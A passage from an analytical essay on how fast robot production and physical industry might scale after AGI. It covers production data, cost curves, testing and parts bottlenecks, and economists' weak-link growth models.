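Binder gets a similar starting speed from much more detailed data, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Binder suggested the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder takes the 2017 US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces the human workers with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output,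 it would double every 20 months.

An economy where AI and robots do the work grows faster than today's because it can use far more investment. Today a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would not slow significantly.

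However, Binder's calculation assumes that technology stays the same, so it describes growth in the number of machines rather than improvement in their design. Larger fleets would probably lead to better designs for a while, since they provide more data and more reasons to redesign parts, but input-output tables can't show how far that improvement would go.

### What factories can make now

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022:

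| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Morgan Stanley began the year forecasting 14,000 for China alone, then raised this to 28,000 and later to 50,000. But its forecast of up to 446,000 a year by 2030 (NDTV, *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*,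 2026) implies a doubling every 15 months, which is much slower than the recent pace.

These figures are a poor measure of how useful the robots are. Epoch AI notes that people buy most humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much productive work. Some American plans have also slipped. Tesla intended to make at least 50,000 of its Optimus robots in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but Elon Musk has since said that the public won't be able to buy one until the end of 2027.

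Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd started from a typical price of $100,000 in January 2025 and assumed that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as they have for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings, which would lower the price to about $10,000. If such a robot ran non-stop for three years, the hardware would cost 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might add the same amount, and electricity about 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects better algorithms to make that negligible within six years.

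At those prices, Todd thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year and that converted car factories might meet it within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight could be used to make 80-kilogram robots, it would produce about 840 million a year. Without the car factories, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion if production doubled every year.

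But robots need parts that cars don't. The scarcest are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch AI's reference design uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many reducers. A reader of Todd's essay similarly objected that the supply of parts limits production far more often than the factory does, and guessed that scaling up would take 20 years.

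Epoch AI also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. It thinks factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The urgency of the Second World War raised growth in American fighter plane production from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

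Even 10 million a year is a hundredth of Todd's figure. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI looks three years ahead and Todd five, but mostly because they make different assumptions about parts and factories. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots, so its estimate is a reasonable guide to the first few years after a breakthrough but a poor one to the following decade.

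### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose that developing a new robot takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent on design and programming and 20 on physical tests. If AGI makes the design and programming a thousand times faster, those 80 weeks shrink to about 13 hours. The tests still take 20 weeks, so the whole project is only about five times faster. Making the design and programming a million times faster would hardly change that, but also halving the testing time would make the project about ten times faster than it was originally.

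Some tests are hard to shorten because they run in real time. To find out whether a gearbox lasts 20,000 hours, engineers can run one continuously for more than two years. Running a thousand gearboxes for 20 hours each gives the same total, but engineers would learn nothing about wear after the first day. Heavier loads make parts fail sooner, but the parts may not fail the same way they would in normal use. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management makes the same point about medicine, where intelligence can improve the choice of experiments but living systems may take years to respond.

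Still, choosing better experiments can save a lot of time. Mukunda describes how the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River because what worked in his small models didn't work at full size. Inexpensive tests and simulations would speed up an AGI's work too, though some would give misleading results.

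Mukunda also uses the Manhattan Project to show that thinking may be only a small part of a physical achievement. The United States gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's figures on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Los Alamos cost $74 million, or 4% of the project's total, so the bomb would have cost almost as much if the work there had been free. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84%.

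Cost is an imperfect measure because thinking also determines how much people have to build. Oak Ridge had two plants that enriched uranium by different methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and each took about a quarter of the budget. Diffusion later made the electromagnetic process obsolete. If planners had known this in 1942, and had known how to get diffusion working in time, they might have avoided building much of the electromagnetic plant. However intelligent they were, they would still have needed enormous factories to produce the uranium.

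Knowledge can be slow to acquire too. Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is so profitable, and that more intelligent systems will also get better at learning by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on.

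### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. When machines make one sector very productive, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, while slower sectors take up more of what people spend. For example, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of recent work by Charles Jones, notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet growth in American income per person stayed at about 2% a year.

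Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same:

output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which means plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They put cognitive labour at about a third of the economy. The table applies their formula to that share and to a much larger one.

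| σ | Output if machines take over a third of the economy | Output if they take over 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

At a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. The remaining tasks are largely physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their model, robotics would therefore be one of the main constraints on the economy after AGI.

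In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If people have to keep doing 5% of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, their estimate of how fast people get better at those tasks. With automation at its historical pace, growth rates in the two cases would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as computers have, incomes in the model would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks still needed people. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

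Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from differences in how seriously people take such bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with about 10% in their faster case.

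Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom machines had replaced elsewhere could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects people would probably have automated the last task by then.

The formula does leave out the extra work that displaced people could do. But the reply depends on those people being able to learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. The reply also depends on labour being the slow part. Twenty times as many workers can wire twenty times as many buildings, but they can't make concrete set faster, shorten a two-year durability test or speed up a permit.

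Redesigning workplaces can also shrink the share of work that is slow to automate. A factory built for robots needn't have the crawl spaces and hand tools that make human dexterity so valuable today. Redesign will help with some tasks more than others, so the weak-link argument is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind software, but not to expect them to stop improving.

### How software and robots could part ways

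Once developers train a better model, they can start thousands of copies on existing chips. Robots share part of this advantage, since a fleet can receive new software overnight. But better hardware, such as an improved hand, requires building new robots or refitting old ones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than AI algorithms.

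Robots also have to carry their power supply. Todd puts Optimus's consumption at about 300 watts, so an eight-hour shift takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Good lithium-ion cells store around 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the robot would need almost 10 kilograms of them. Better software can reduce the energy a robot wastes, but not increase how much the cells store. This hardly matters in a warehouse, where a robot can swap batteries. Stronger motors and gears are usually heavier too, so the robot needs more power to move them. An AGI might find better materials, but someone would have to make and test them.

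Machine intelligence could therefore keep improving while robotics slowed. If robot hands stayed clumsy and their joints kept wearing out, companies might prefer to have AI direct human workers, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion, or might keep using simple machines. Lee says that for most tasks a cheaper, more durable robot can already do 90% of the work, with a person doing the rest. Six years ago he visited Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches, and thought such robots would soon be everywhere. The hardware worked and the company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects this is because of thin profits and the cost of keeping them running.

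Conversely, robotics and physical production could keep advancing even if the best AI models stopped improving soon after AGI. Binder's calculation would be unaffected, because it assumes no intelligence beyond the human level and no new technology. The number of robots could keep doubling for years, and if Todd's 20% figure held, every three doublings would roughly halve their cost. Engineers, human or artificial, could also keep improving hands and batteries. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to think so is that a software loop needs a steady supply of new ideas, while factories can build more factories from existing designs.

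Growth in physical production could also restart progress in software. Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry to expand the supply of energy and computing power, the inputs that may run short around 2030. That expansion would come late if robots took a decade or more to become useful. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and robots could maintain and expand their own infrastructure without people. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.
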